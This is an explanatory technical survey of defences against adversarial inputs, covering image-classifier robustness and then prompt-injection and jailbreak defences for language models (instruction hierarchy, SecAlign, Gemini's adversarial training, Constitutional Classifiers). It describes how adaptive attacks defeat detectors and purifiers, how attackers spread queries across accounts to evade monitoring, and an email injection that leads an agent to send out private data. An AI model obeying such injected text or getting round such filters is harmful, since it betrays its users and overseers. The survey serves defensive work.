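Adversarial training protects against the changes in S but does not guarantee protection against others. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with thick artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. The fog result is not typical, because adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of damage to pictures, such as noise and blur. A team building an outdoor camera system would still want to know about this weakness before release.

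A "small" change can mean different things. A limit of 8/255 per value lets an attacker alter the whole picture faintly but forbids a strong change anywhere. Another common limit is on Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can shift a single value by half its range or make smaller changes to many values. RobustBench ranks models separately for the two limits, and the best model for the Euclidean limit reached 84.97%. That figure can't be compared with the 73.71%, because it comes from a different model tested against a different attacker.

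### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training produces a model that has withstood known attacks. Cohen and colleagues offer a proof instead, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method changes how the system answers:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and return the most common class.
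3. From the votes, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the answer within the Euclidean distance

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. Changing the input by a Euclidean distance of less than 1.16 cannot alter the majority answer.

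The proof is easiest to see by picturing the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary that the cloud moves straight towards. If a share p of the copies starts on the correct side, that boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. Once the attacker has moved the input that far, the centre of the cloud is on the boundary and half the copies vote for another class. A boundary of any other shape would lose votes no faster, so the guarantee holds for every classifier.

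A radius of 1.16 is smaller than it may sound. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values. An attacker who moves each by 8/255 covers a Euclidean distance of

(8/255) · √3,072 ≈ 1.74

so the certificate doesn't cover the attack in the RobustBench test. It does cover attacks that move every value by up to about 5/255. For an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, with 150,528 values, the same radius covers a uniform change of only 0.8/255, less than one step of brightness. Larger pictures therefore need a larger radius for the same protection per pixel.

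Engineers can increase the radius by raising σ, but this makes the pictures noisier. At σ = 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise hides much of a picture's fine detail. Even a classifier trained on noisy pictures will get more of them wrong, and p will be lower for many of the pictures it still gets right.

They can also increase the number of copies. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The table gives the largest radius that n copies can ever certify with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%:

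| Noisy copies | Lower bound p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Certifying the radius of 1.16 takes nearly 700 runs of the model even if every vote agrees. If one run takes 5 milliseconds, 1,000 copies processed one at a time take 5 seconds. That may be acceptable for a few medical scans a day but not for a car's camera. A system that needs only the majority answer can use far fewer copies, but the answer won't have a certificate.

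*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends Cohen and colleagues' guarantee to noise that does not follow a normal distribution. With noise that randomly changes training labels instead of pixel values, the same reasoning certifies a classifier against an attacker who alters some of those labels.

RobustBench's rules exclude randomized defences from the ranking, though Croce and colleagues acknowledge that Cohen and colleagues' method is different because it has a proof. The CIFAR-10 list does include one model from another family of certified defences, which calculates limits on how far a change to the input can spread through the network. The model's clean accuracy is 44.73%. It provably classifies 32.24% of images correctly under any perturbation within ε = 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof accounts for nearly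 all of its robustness. But the best adversarially trained model withstands AutoAttack on more than twice as many images. Some of that gap is due to age and size, since the certified model is a small network from 2020.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), and for a short time it seemed to offer a defence that needed much less computation. Engineers train a network normally and record the probabilities it gives each class for every training picture. They then train the network again with those probabilities in place of the labels. A picture labelled "7" might now count as 90% a seven and 8% a one. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains that the method adapted an existing technique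 for passing knowledge from a large network to a smaller one.

In Papernot and colleagues' tests, defensive distillation reduced the attack success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They explained that the gradients attackers follow had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

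The weakness of defensive distillation was its reliance on tiny gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the second training had only inflated the scores that the network's last step, the softmax, turns into probabilities. If the top score leads the next by 69, the second class gets a probability of about e⁻⁶⁹ ≈ 10⁻³⁰, and a small change to the picture has no measurable effect on it. Dividing the scores by 10 keeps the ranking of the classes the same but reduces the lead to 6.9. This raises the probability to about 0.001, which is large enough for an attacker to measure how small changes to the picture affect it.

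Carlini and Wagner did this, made two other minor adjustments, and got the network to misread 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit they had chosen. They changed an average of 4.7% of the pixels in each image. The network was no more resistant to the attack than one without the defence.

The name "distillation" still causes confusion, because OWASP's description of adversarial robust distillation would also fit defensive distillation, which has been broken. A buyer whose supplier says it uses distillation should ask how the teacher model was made robust and whether anyone has attacked the student model with full access to it.

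### When small changes match a real threat

Robustness within ε is most useful against an attacker who can set the exact values that reach the model and has a reason to keep the change small, usually because a person or another program will also check the input. Many real attackers meet only one of these conditions or neither.

An attacker usually can't control the exact pixel values that a car's camera records from a road sign, because they change with distance, angle and weather. A change of 8/255 would also be hard to print and harder to photograph. Stickers are more practical, but they alter a few pixels completely, so a test that limits the change to every pixel excludes them. They may also be easier to find, since the OWASP AI Exchange estimates that an attacker needs only tens of queries to find a patch. Training for ε = 8/255 therefore prepares the car's classifier for a different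 attack and, going by the fog example, may make it perform worse in bad weather.

Malware doesn't meet the second condition. An attacker can add thousands of unused bytes to a malicious program without anyone noticing or caring. Yet altering a single byte of working code may break the program, so many of the changes that a small ε allows are useless to the attacker. Mądry and colleagues' formula can accommodate this because S may be any set of changes, so engineers could limit it to edits that leave the program working, such as adding unused sections or renaming functions. Searching for adversarial examples is then harder, since gradients don't point to valid edits, and the training protects only against the edits in S. Text raises a similar difficulty for language models.

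Content moderation comes closest to meeting both conditions, because someone who uploads a banned picture controls every pixel and wants viewers to see it unspoiled. The uploader can make slight changes to the pixels, but can also crop the picture, mirror it or add a border without bothering viewers. A moderation model therefore has to withstand edits like these as well as perturbations within ε.

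It also faces attackers who can choose which picture to use. Suppose a moderation model were as robust as the best CIFAR-10 model, and an uploader had ten banned pictures. If the model's weaknesses on different pictures are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten can be altered to get through is

1 − 0.7371¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. A platform that needs to stop every copy of one particular picture would do better to look at how the model performs on that picture than at its average.

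## Detecting and altering adversarial inputs

Even the best adversarially trained classifier on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack, and many teams use a model they can't retrain. They can still put filters around it. A detector flags individual inputs that look adversarial. A distortion filter changes every input to disrupt any finely tuned perturbation before it reaches the model. Query monitoring checks for the long series of similar inputs that an attacker often needs to develop an attack.

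These filters can also protect models that classify sound, files or records, but each kind of data needs its own measure of what is unusual. For records, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the fields normally vary together. An income of €20,000 and a loan of €900,000 may each be common in a bank's files, but an application that combines them is suspicious. For sound, the Exchange suggests comparing summaries of the frequencies in each short stretch of a recording. The tests described below all used pictures, and their figures may not hold for other data.

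### Judging single inputs

Some detectors calculate a statistic that should differ between ordinary and adversarial inputs. Others use a second network:

1. Attack the classifier to make an adversarial version of each training picture.
2. Train the second network to tell the originals from the adversarial versions, using either the pictures themselves or the classifier's activations.
3. Choose a threshold on ordinary pictures, and flag every new input that scores above it.

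In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt several detectors that use a second network and confirmed that these caught about 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. They then tested ten detectors of various kinds against a stronger attack, with three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker either didn't know there was a detector, knew everything about it, or knew its design but had to practise on a copy trained on other data.

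Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. None withstood the attacker who knew everything about the detector. The table shows three of the detectors. The last column gives the average change the attacker had to make to a picture, measured as a Euclidean distance, first without the detector and then with it.

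| Detector | Pictures | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network that sees the picture | Digits | 98% | 2.05, then 2.31 |
| Second network that sees the activations | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% of harmless pictures flagged | 0.169, then 0.227 |
| Randomly disabled neurons | Digits | 75% | 2.05, then 3.68 |
| Randomly disabled neurons | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2, then 1.1 |

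The detectors that used a second network were the weakest of the ten. An attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two at once, so these detectors barely increased how much the attacker had to change an input.

The detector in the bottom two rows runs each picture through the classifier about 30 times, disabling different neurons each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first attack. A team that stopped there would have reported a fairly strong defence, but a revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. That attack needed changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them.

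Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test pictures. One measured how far a picture varied in directions along which ordinary pictures hardly vary. It easily separated adversarial handwritten digits from real ones because the real digits had black borders, where the attack left faint grey marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 pictures, which have no such border. Another detector flagged pictures whose features were far from those of the training pictures in the same class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version of a picture was more typical by this measure than the original 80% of the time.

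Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. In a test against one detector that was a second neural network, an attacker who didn't know its parameters altered images of digits to fool a copy of it. These images got past the real detector 84% of the time, or 98% when the changes were 28% larger.

### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that withstands input changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half that size. Detection is therefore only somewhat easier than correct classification by this measure, although designers often turned to it because it seemed easier.

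In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every picture within ε of x. It must accept x itself, because otherwise a filter that rejected everything would count as perfect.

Suppose someone has such a detector. The following procedure turns it into an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2. Let x̂ be the picture that arrives, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from x:

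1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts. Call this picture x′ and return the detector's answer for x′.

The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture, but that picture can't be far from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

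Here d is the distance between two pictures. The detector is robust at ε, so the classifier is right about any picture the detector accepts within that distance, including x̂.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Two errors can't turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

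The new classifier is too slow to use, because a picture has an astronomical number of neighbours and no known method reliably finds one that the detector accepts when the detector is a deep network. The proof still helps in judging claims. If a detector is 90% robust at 8/255, then there is a slow classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, so anyone who doubts that such a classifier exists should be equally doubtful about the detector.

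Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers reported only error rates, so he calculated a minimum for the robust accuracy they claimed:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean pictures)

One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives at least 56% for changes up to a Euclidean distance of 4. This implied a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2, where the best classifier he knew of had 10%. Another detector was claimed to reach 75% at distance 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. Three of the 14 papers had proposed detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

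The theorem doesn't prove the 12 claims false, because a slow classifier might in principle be more robust than a fast one, which would make a good detector less surprising. Tramèr doubts that slow classifiers are more robust, because nobody has found a way to improve robustness by giving a classifier unlimited time to classify an input, and the evidence suggested that robust classifiers lacked data more than computing power. The classifiers that have since set robustness records used far more computation, but in training, along with millions of generated pictures.

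Defences with proofs support his view. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% against changes of up to 8/255, almost exactly as the theorem predicts. A detector may therefore usefully double the change that a system tolerates. If a detector is claimed to do far better than this, it was probably tested with a weak attack. Even a detector with a more modest claim still has to withstand an adaptive attack.

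### Comparing an input with a simpler copy

Feature squeezing compares a model's class probabilities for an input with those for a less detailed copy, made by reducing the number of colour levels or blurring slightly. It flags the input if the probabilities differ by more than a threshold.

An ordinary picture of a cat might score 90% for "cat" before squeezing and 85% after. If a picture scores 90% for "dog" before squeezing and 30% after, the first score probably depended on fine detail that an attacker added.

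Feature squeezing is one of the 12 detectors with implausible results. Its reported error rates imply at least 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet photographs at a Euclidean distance of 1, while the adversarially trained classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had 54% at half that distance. He also cites earlier work in which stronger attacks defeated simple approaches such as compression and noise removal.

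A team can blur each picture and classify only the blurred version. Carlini and Wagner found that averaging each pixel with its neighbours corrected the model's answer on 80% of the adversarial digits that only just fooled it. But a blur is a fixed calculation, so it works like one more layer of the network. When they attacked the blur and the classifier together, the attack needed no larger changes to the pictures than it did without the blur.

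### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification replaces the blur with an image generator. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure:

1. Mix the picture with random noise, which drowns out small perturbations.
2. Run a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, to remove the noise in many small steps.
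3. Give the cleaned picture to the classifier.

If x is the incoming picture and z is random noise, the noisy picture is

√a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the team adds more noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place. With too much, the diffusion model has to invent most of the picture and may turn a cat into a dog. The best amount also depends on the attack, and larger perturbations need more noise.

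DiffPure needs no change to the classifier and isn't limited to one kind of perturbation. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it kept 70.0% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255 and 55.0% against an attack that slightly shifts parts of the picture. A classifier adversarially trained only on pixel changes scored 49.0% and 4.8%. DiffPure also beat the best adversarially trained networks of the same design at the time, although it lowered accuracy on clean images to about 89%.

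These results were hard to check. An attacker has to follow the gradient back through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a great deal of memory, and the noise is different every time. Later attacks dealt with both problems better:

| Attack on diffusion purification | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Rough substitute for the purifier's gradient (2022) | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack, with gradients calculated through the purifier (2022) | 70.64% |
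| Full gradients, with more steps and more averaging over the noise (2024) | 45.83% |
| As a diagnostic test, an attacker who also knows the random noise | 16.8% |

The substitute in the top row assumes that the purifier hardly changes a picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found this nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression but not of diffusion models, which change even clean pictures considerably. So if an attack that works against blurring fails against a diffusion purifier, that doesn't show the purifier is robust. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, were among those who questioned whether the usual attacks suited this defence. The 45.83% comes from *ADBM* (2024), which attacked DiffPure before proposing a new purifier.

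*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the 16.8%. A real attacker would not know the noise, which the system draws afresh for each picture, so 45.83% is the fairer measure of protection. The lower figure suggests that much of the protection comes from this randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that the purifier mostly fails to remove the perturbation and that its randomness prevents the attacker from finding a good direction. Nie and colleagues' own results support this, since accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they denoised without randomness. *Shared Vulnerabilities* likewise found that purification seldom restores the original input and mostly smooths the perturbation.

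Attacks have continued to improve. According to *FlowPure* (2025), researchers have frequently overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification, and the strongest attack at the time found the random denoising paths that were easiest to exploit. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues introduced another attack, DiffBreak, which makes broad, smooth changes that resemble the natural variation in a picture, so a denoiser tends not to remove them. In tests reported by *TARO* (2026), it reduced accuracy to 0.0% with two standard diffusion purifiers. This figure isn't comparable with the 45.83%, because DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks rather than keeping every pixel change within ε. The purifier that *TARO* proposes did much better, but so far only its designers have reported this result.

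On this evidence, diffusion purification protects less well than the best adversarial training, which kept over 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A team that can't retrain its classifier may still prefer purification to no protection. In Nie and colleagues' tests, combining purification with an adversarially trained classifier scored better than either alone, but the size of that gain remains uncertain until someone repeats the test with the newer attacks.

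### Purifying the pictures that an agent sees

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on larger and more varied pictures. In their test, an AI agent looks at a web shop page with five products and picks the one its user asked for. The attacker controls the photo of a wrong product and can change each pixel value by up to 64/255, enough for people to see the change but still recognise the product. Without a filter, the most effective single type of attack made the agent pick the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

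The comparison is unusually fair, because the three filters in the table cost about the same accuracy on unaltered pages, between 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points. The other columns show how often the agent still chose correctly:

| Filter | Attacker doesn't know the filter | Attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

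The attacker's knowledge removed most of the protection from the two low-compute filters and about a third of it from the purifier. A version of the purifier that added more noise kept 80.8% but lost 5.3 points on unaltered pages. Lin and colleagues call the adaptive results for the purifiers upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. With only 60 pages tested, the true value for the 57.5% result could be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

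Installation details can matter as much as the choice of purifier. Most diffusion models work on pictures of a fixed size, so earlier systems shrank every picture to 256 by 256 pixels. When the agent had to read text in photographs, shrinking them first lowered its accuracy by 35.7 points. Cutting each photograph into overlapping tiles and purifying those lowered it by 4.0 points, but required a vote over 20 purified copies. Each copy took 1.41 seconds on a fast data-centre chip, so a photograph would take about 28 seconds if the copies ran one after another. On the shop pages, four copies at 1.05 seconds each were enough.

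Two ideas for reducing the damage to clean pictures didn't work. The first was a purifier that estimates how much noise each picture needs. It kept 56.7% accuracy against the unaware attacker, while a fixed amount of noise that did the same damage to clean pages kept 75.0%. The attacker's smooth changes looked like ordinary content, so the estimate barely rose. The second was to purify only the product photos, which didn't help because nearly all the lost accuracy came from purifying those photos. The agent's decision depends on the same small areas that the attacker alters and the purifier degrades.

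### Slowing and spotting the search

A rate limit slows an attacker who has to search by trial and error. In the OWASP AI Exchange's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute, which gives a team time to notice it if they are monitoring the system.

The calculation assumes one account. With 100 accounts, the attacker needs 100 queries from each and finishes in 100 minutes. The Exchange therefore recommends limiting queries overall as well as per user, and adding checks that make new accounts harder to open. An overall limit low enough to stop a patient attacker may also lock out customers. Some systems, such as emergency dispatch or fraud detection on live payments, can't make users wait.

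Hiding a model's confidence scores means an attacker needs more queries to find an input that fools it. If a small change to a picture lowers the score for "cat" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker learns that the change helped. If the system shows only "cat" both times, the attacker learns almost nothing. Rounding to one decimal place has the same effect here, since both scores become 0.9, and it suits medical systems whose users need some idea of the model's certainty. The attacker can still estimate the scores by making many small variations and noting when the label changes. OWASP compares hiding scores to gradient masking, which fails easily when used alone.

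Query monitoring looks for the search itself, which tends to produce many almost identical inputs:

1. Store a compact description of each input, together with the account and the time.
2. Compare each new input with earlier ones from the same account or source.
3. Count how many are nearly identical within a chosen period.
4. If the count passes a threshold, slow the account, block it or alert a person.

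The comparison should go back further than the last few inputs, because an attacker can mix in unrelated pictures. A steady rise in the model's confidence across similar inputs is another warning sign. Harmless users can trigger the same alarm, such as a photographer who uploads 40 shots of one scene or a customer testing the product.

An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts leaves only a few similar inputs in each. Comparing inputs across all accounts would find more of them, but it takes more storage and computation and would also flag a popular picture that thousands of people upload. An attacker who guesses the similarity threshold could make successive inputs less alike, though they would probably learn less from each. The OWASP AI Exchange gives no detection rates for query monitoring, so a team has to measure its own. It can do this by running a black-box attack from one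 account and from many, adapting the attack to the monitor, and recording whether the alarm comes before the attack succeeds.

None of these three controls stops a transfer attack, because the attacker searches for adversarial inputs on another model. When Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data, adversarial examples made for one fooled the other 98% of the time, though the changes had to be about two and a half times as large as in a direct attack. The web-shop agent is even easier to attack this way, because it runs on an open model that anyone can download. A detector or purifier does at least process transferred inputs, because it works on each input separately.

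### Where filters help

Filters are most useful against attackers who don't know about them or don't adapt to them. Someone who attacks a moderation system with a downloaded tool may use the same attack that the system's detector was trained on. How much a filter helps depends on how many attackers are careless, and on whether a careful one can sell a working method to the rest.

Visible patches are a better target for detection than faint perturbations. A patch concentrates large changes in one place, which may stand out from the rest of the picture. Tramèr's proof also doesn't rule out a strong patch detector, because it adds two distances, and this doesn't work for patches. If one change puts a sticker in the left corner and the next puts one in the right, each change is a single small patch, but the two combined are not. Detection also matters more for patches because a rate limit does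 little against an attack that needs only tens of queries.

Adversarial patches printed as real stickers are harder to detect than digital ones. The OWASP AI Exchange explains that a camera adds noise to the whole picture, which makes the statistical traces of a patch harder to find, and that general detectors often need changes before they work on patches. A team should therefore test a patch detector on photographs of printed patches, taken at realistic distances and in realistic light.

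A detector that raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking inputs can still help investigators. OWASP recommends recording each input with its time, account, model version, output and any filter warnings, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a fraudulent payment or a banned picture gets through, investigators can search the log for similar inputs, find other accounts that sent them, and check whether earlier attempts succeeded. Engineers can then add the confirmed examples to the test set and to adversarial training. After a transfer attack, the log may contain only the input that worked, because the attacker developed it on a different model.

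## Language models: training against hostile text and filtering it

Tests of an image classifier's robustness limit how much an attacker may change each pixel, but text has no natural equivalent of this limit, ε. A language model also writes free text, follows instructions and often operates tools, whereas an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. Engineers still train language models to resist hostile text and filter their inputs and outputs.

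### Why text has no ε

A picture of a cat still shows the cat after every colour value has moved by 8/255, but text has no equally small change. Changing one letter can turn "now" into "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. The number of changed characters is therefore a poor measure of whether a reader would notice a change or whether it matters.

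Attackers often have no original text to stay close to. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page can write a whole new paragraph, and a jailbreak may run to several pages. As in the search for triggers, there are far too many possible texts to cover, so engineers can train on only a tiny sample.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the method that worked best for images, is weaker on text. It depends on finding nearly the worst allowed change at every training step, and on images the gradient makes that change quick to find. On text, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call gradient-based searches unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Skilled people experimenting by hand often do better.

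The correct response also depends on who wrote the words. An assistant should obey "delete the old invoices" when its user writes it, but not when it appears in an email the user asked it to summarise. Chat systems put markers around each part of the input, but the model has learned to treat the parts differently only from examples.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes training a language model to rank instructions by source and, when two conflict, to follow the one with the higher rank. It compares a model without this training to a computer that runs every instruction, even one from a stranger, in kernel mode, where a program can do anything on the machine. Operating systems keep ordinary programs out of that mode.

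Suppose a shop tells its assistant never to give out customers' addresses. A customer asks about an order, and a note attached to the order contains a request for all the addresses on file. The shop's instruction ranks highest and the note lowest, so the assistant should answer the customer and ignore the note. If the customer wants the answer in French and the shop has no rule about languages, the request conflicts with nothing, so the assistant should use French.

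The original method ranked instructions in three levels, and its developers trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of conflicts between them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. These can conflict in ten pairs instead of three, so the training needs many more kinds of example. The newer method also penalises some violations, such as letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules, more than violations further down the ranking.

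Training makes a language model more likely to respect the ranking of instructions, but it does not enforce that ranking the way a processor enforces privileges, regardless of what a program contains. An attacker can search for wording that makes the model less likely to respect the ranking.

### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (2024) concentrates on one kind of conflict, an instruction that turns up inside data. Training a model only on the right response to such an input leaves out half of the lesson, so SecAlign also includes the wrong response and steers the model away from it. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives an improved recipe:

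1. Take a training example that consists of an instruction and some data, such as "Summarise this review" and a review.
2. Take another example, such as "Translate this recipe" and a recipe, and insert it at a random position in the review.
3. Have the original model answer the two examples separately. Its summary becomes the preferred answer and its translation the rejected one.
4. Train the model to prefer the summary when it receives the mixed input.

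Nobody has to write or rate answers, because the rule that the model shouldn't follow instructions found in data is simple enough to apply automatically. Placing the injected instructions at random positions helps because a model that had only seen them at the end of a text might learn to ignore the ends of documents. Training on the model's own answers helps preserve its style, which training on somebody else's summaries might change.

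The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For one pair of answers, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) ] )

x is the mixed input, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the translation, the bracket becomes ln 4 and the loss falls to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

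In *SecAlign*'s own tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack succeeded 8% of the time after training, and the model remained as useful as before. *Meta SecAlign* applies the improved recipe to Llama-3.3 70B, and the trained model needs no extra computation to run. Nasr and colleagues tested both versions of the 70-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while reading messages and files that may contain hostile instructions. They measured attack success as the share of scenarios in which the attacker reached the goal.

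| | Llama-3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 56.7% | 73.2% |
| Success of a fixed, known attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of an adaptive attack, up to 800 attempts | 100% | 96% |
| Median attempts before the first success | 14 | 37 |

Training nearly eliminated the known attack, and the model completed more ordinary tasks. It also more than doubled the number of attempts the adaptive attacker needed, to 37. But an automated attacker can make that many very quickly, so training gives little protection against attackers who adapt.

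### Training against an automated attacker

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains Gemini against attacks that adapt as the model changes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In the main scenario, a user asks the assistant to summarise recent emails, one of which comes from an attacker. The attack counts as successful only if the model issues a correctly formatted function call that would send the user's private information to the attacker.

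The attacker in these tests doesn't know the private information and doesn't control the user's request, so the hostile text has to work across many invented conversations. Shi and colleagues consider such general-purpose text the most worrying kind because an attacker can prepare it once and send it to many people.

Google used what it learned from attacking Gemini 2.0 to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples. According to Shi and colleagues, this kind of training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, whereas image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on clean images. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. A team that switches to a more capable model therefore has to repeat its attack tests, because the new model may be less safe.

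Shi and colleagues don't consider adversarial training a sufficient defence, because nobody can list all possible attacks. Later results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences support their caution. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, a fixed attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios, and an adaptive attack succeeded in all of them after a median of 13 attempts. These tests left out the safeguards Google puts around the model in its products.

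OpenAI uses a similar approach with an attacking model called GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red that strengthens the model's resistance while preserving its ability to finish legitimate tasks. This appears closer to Mądry and colleagues' method than training on a fixed collection of attacks would be.

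In OpenAI's own tests, indirect prompt injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against its successor, GPT-6 Astra. For direct attacks, the rates were about 0.05% and 0.01%. However, the test attacks came from GPT-Red, which was also used in training, and a model usually does best against the kind of attacker it trained with. For jailbreaks, OpenAI partly avoided this problem by taking half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacking model that it hadn't used in training.

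### Building a filter from written rules

Anthropic's best-known filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), were designed to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on nearly all questions is more dangerous than one that works on a single question.

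The filters learn from data that language models generate:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category and answers to them.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. An attacking model invents further examples.
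4. Engineers add harmless texts collected from contractors.
5. They fine-tune one language model to judge inputs and another to judge outputs.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry might block all chemistry. When a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new training data.

The input filter reads the complete prompt before the main model answers. The output filter runs as the answer is generated. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as that probability passes a threshold. If four successive tokens would score 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 stops the answer at the third. Because one high score is enough to stop the answer, the later part of training increasingly uses the highest score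 so far instead of each token's own score.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, but in none of them had the model answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

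One apparently successful attack was due to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged the text. Teams should therefore test attacks on the installed system as well as on the filter.

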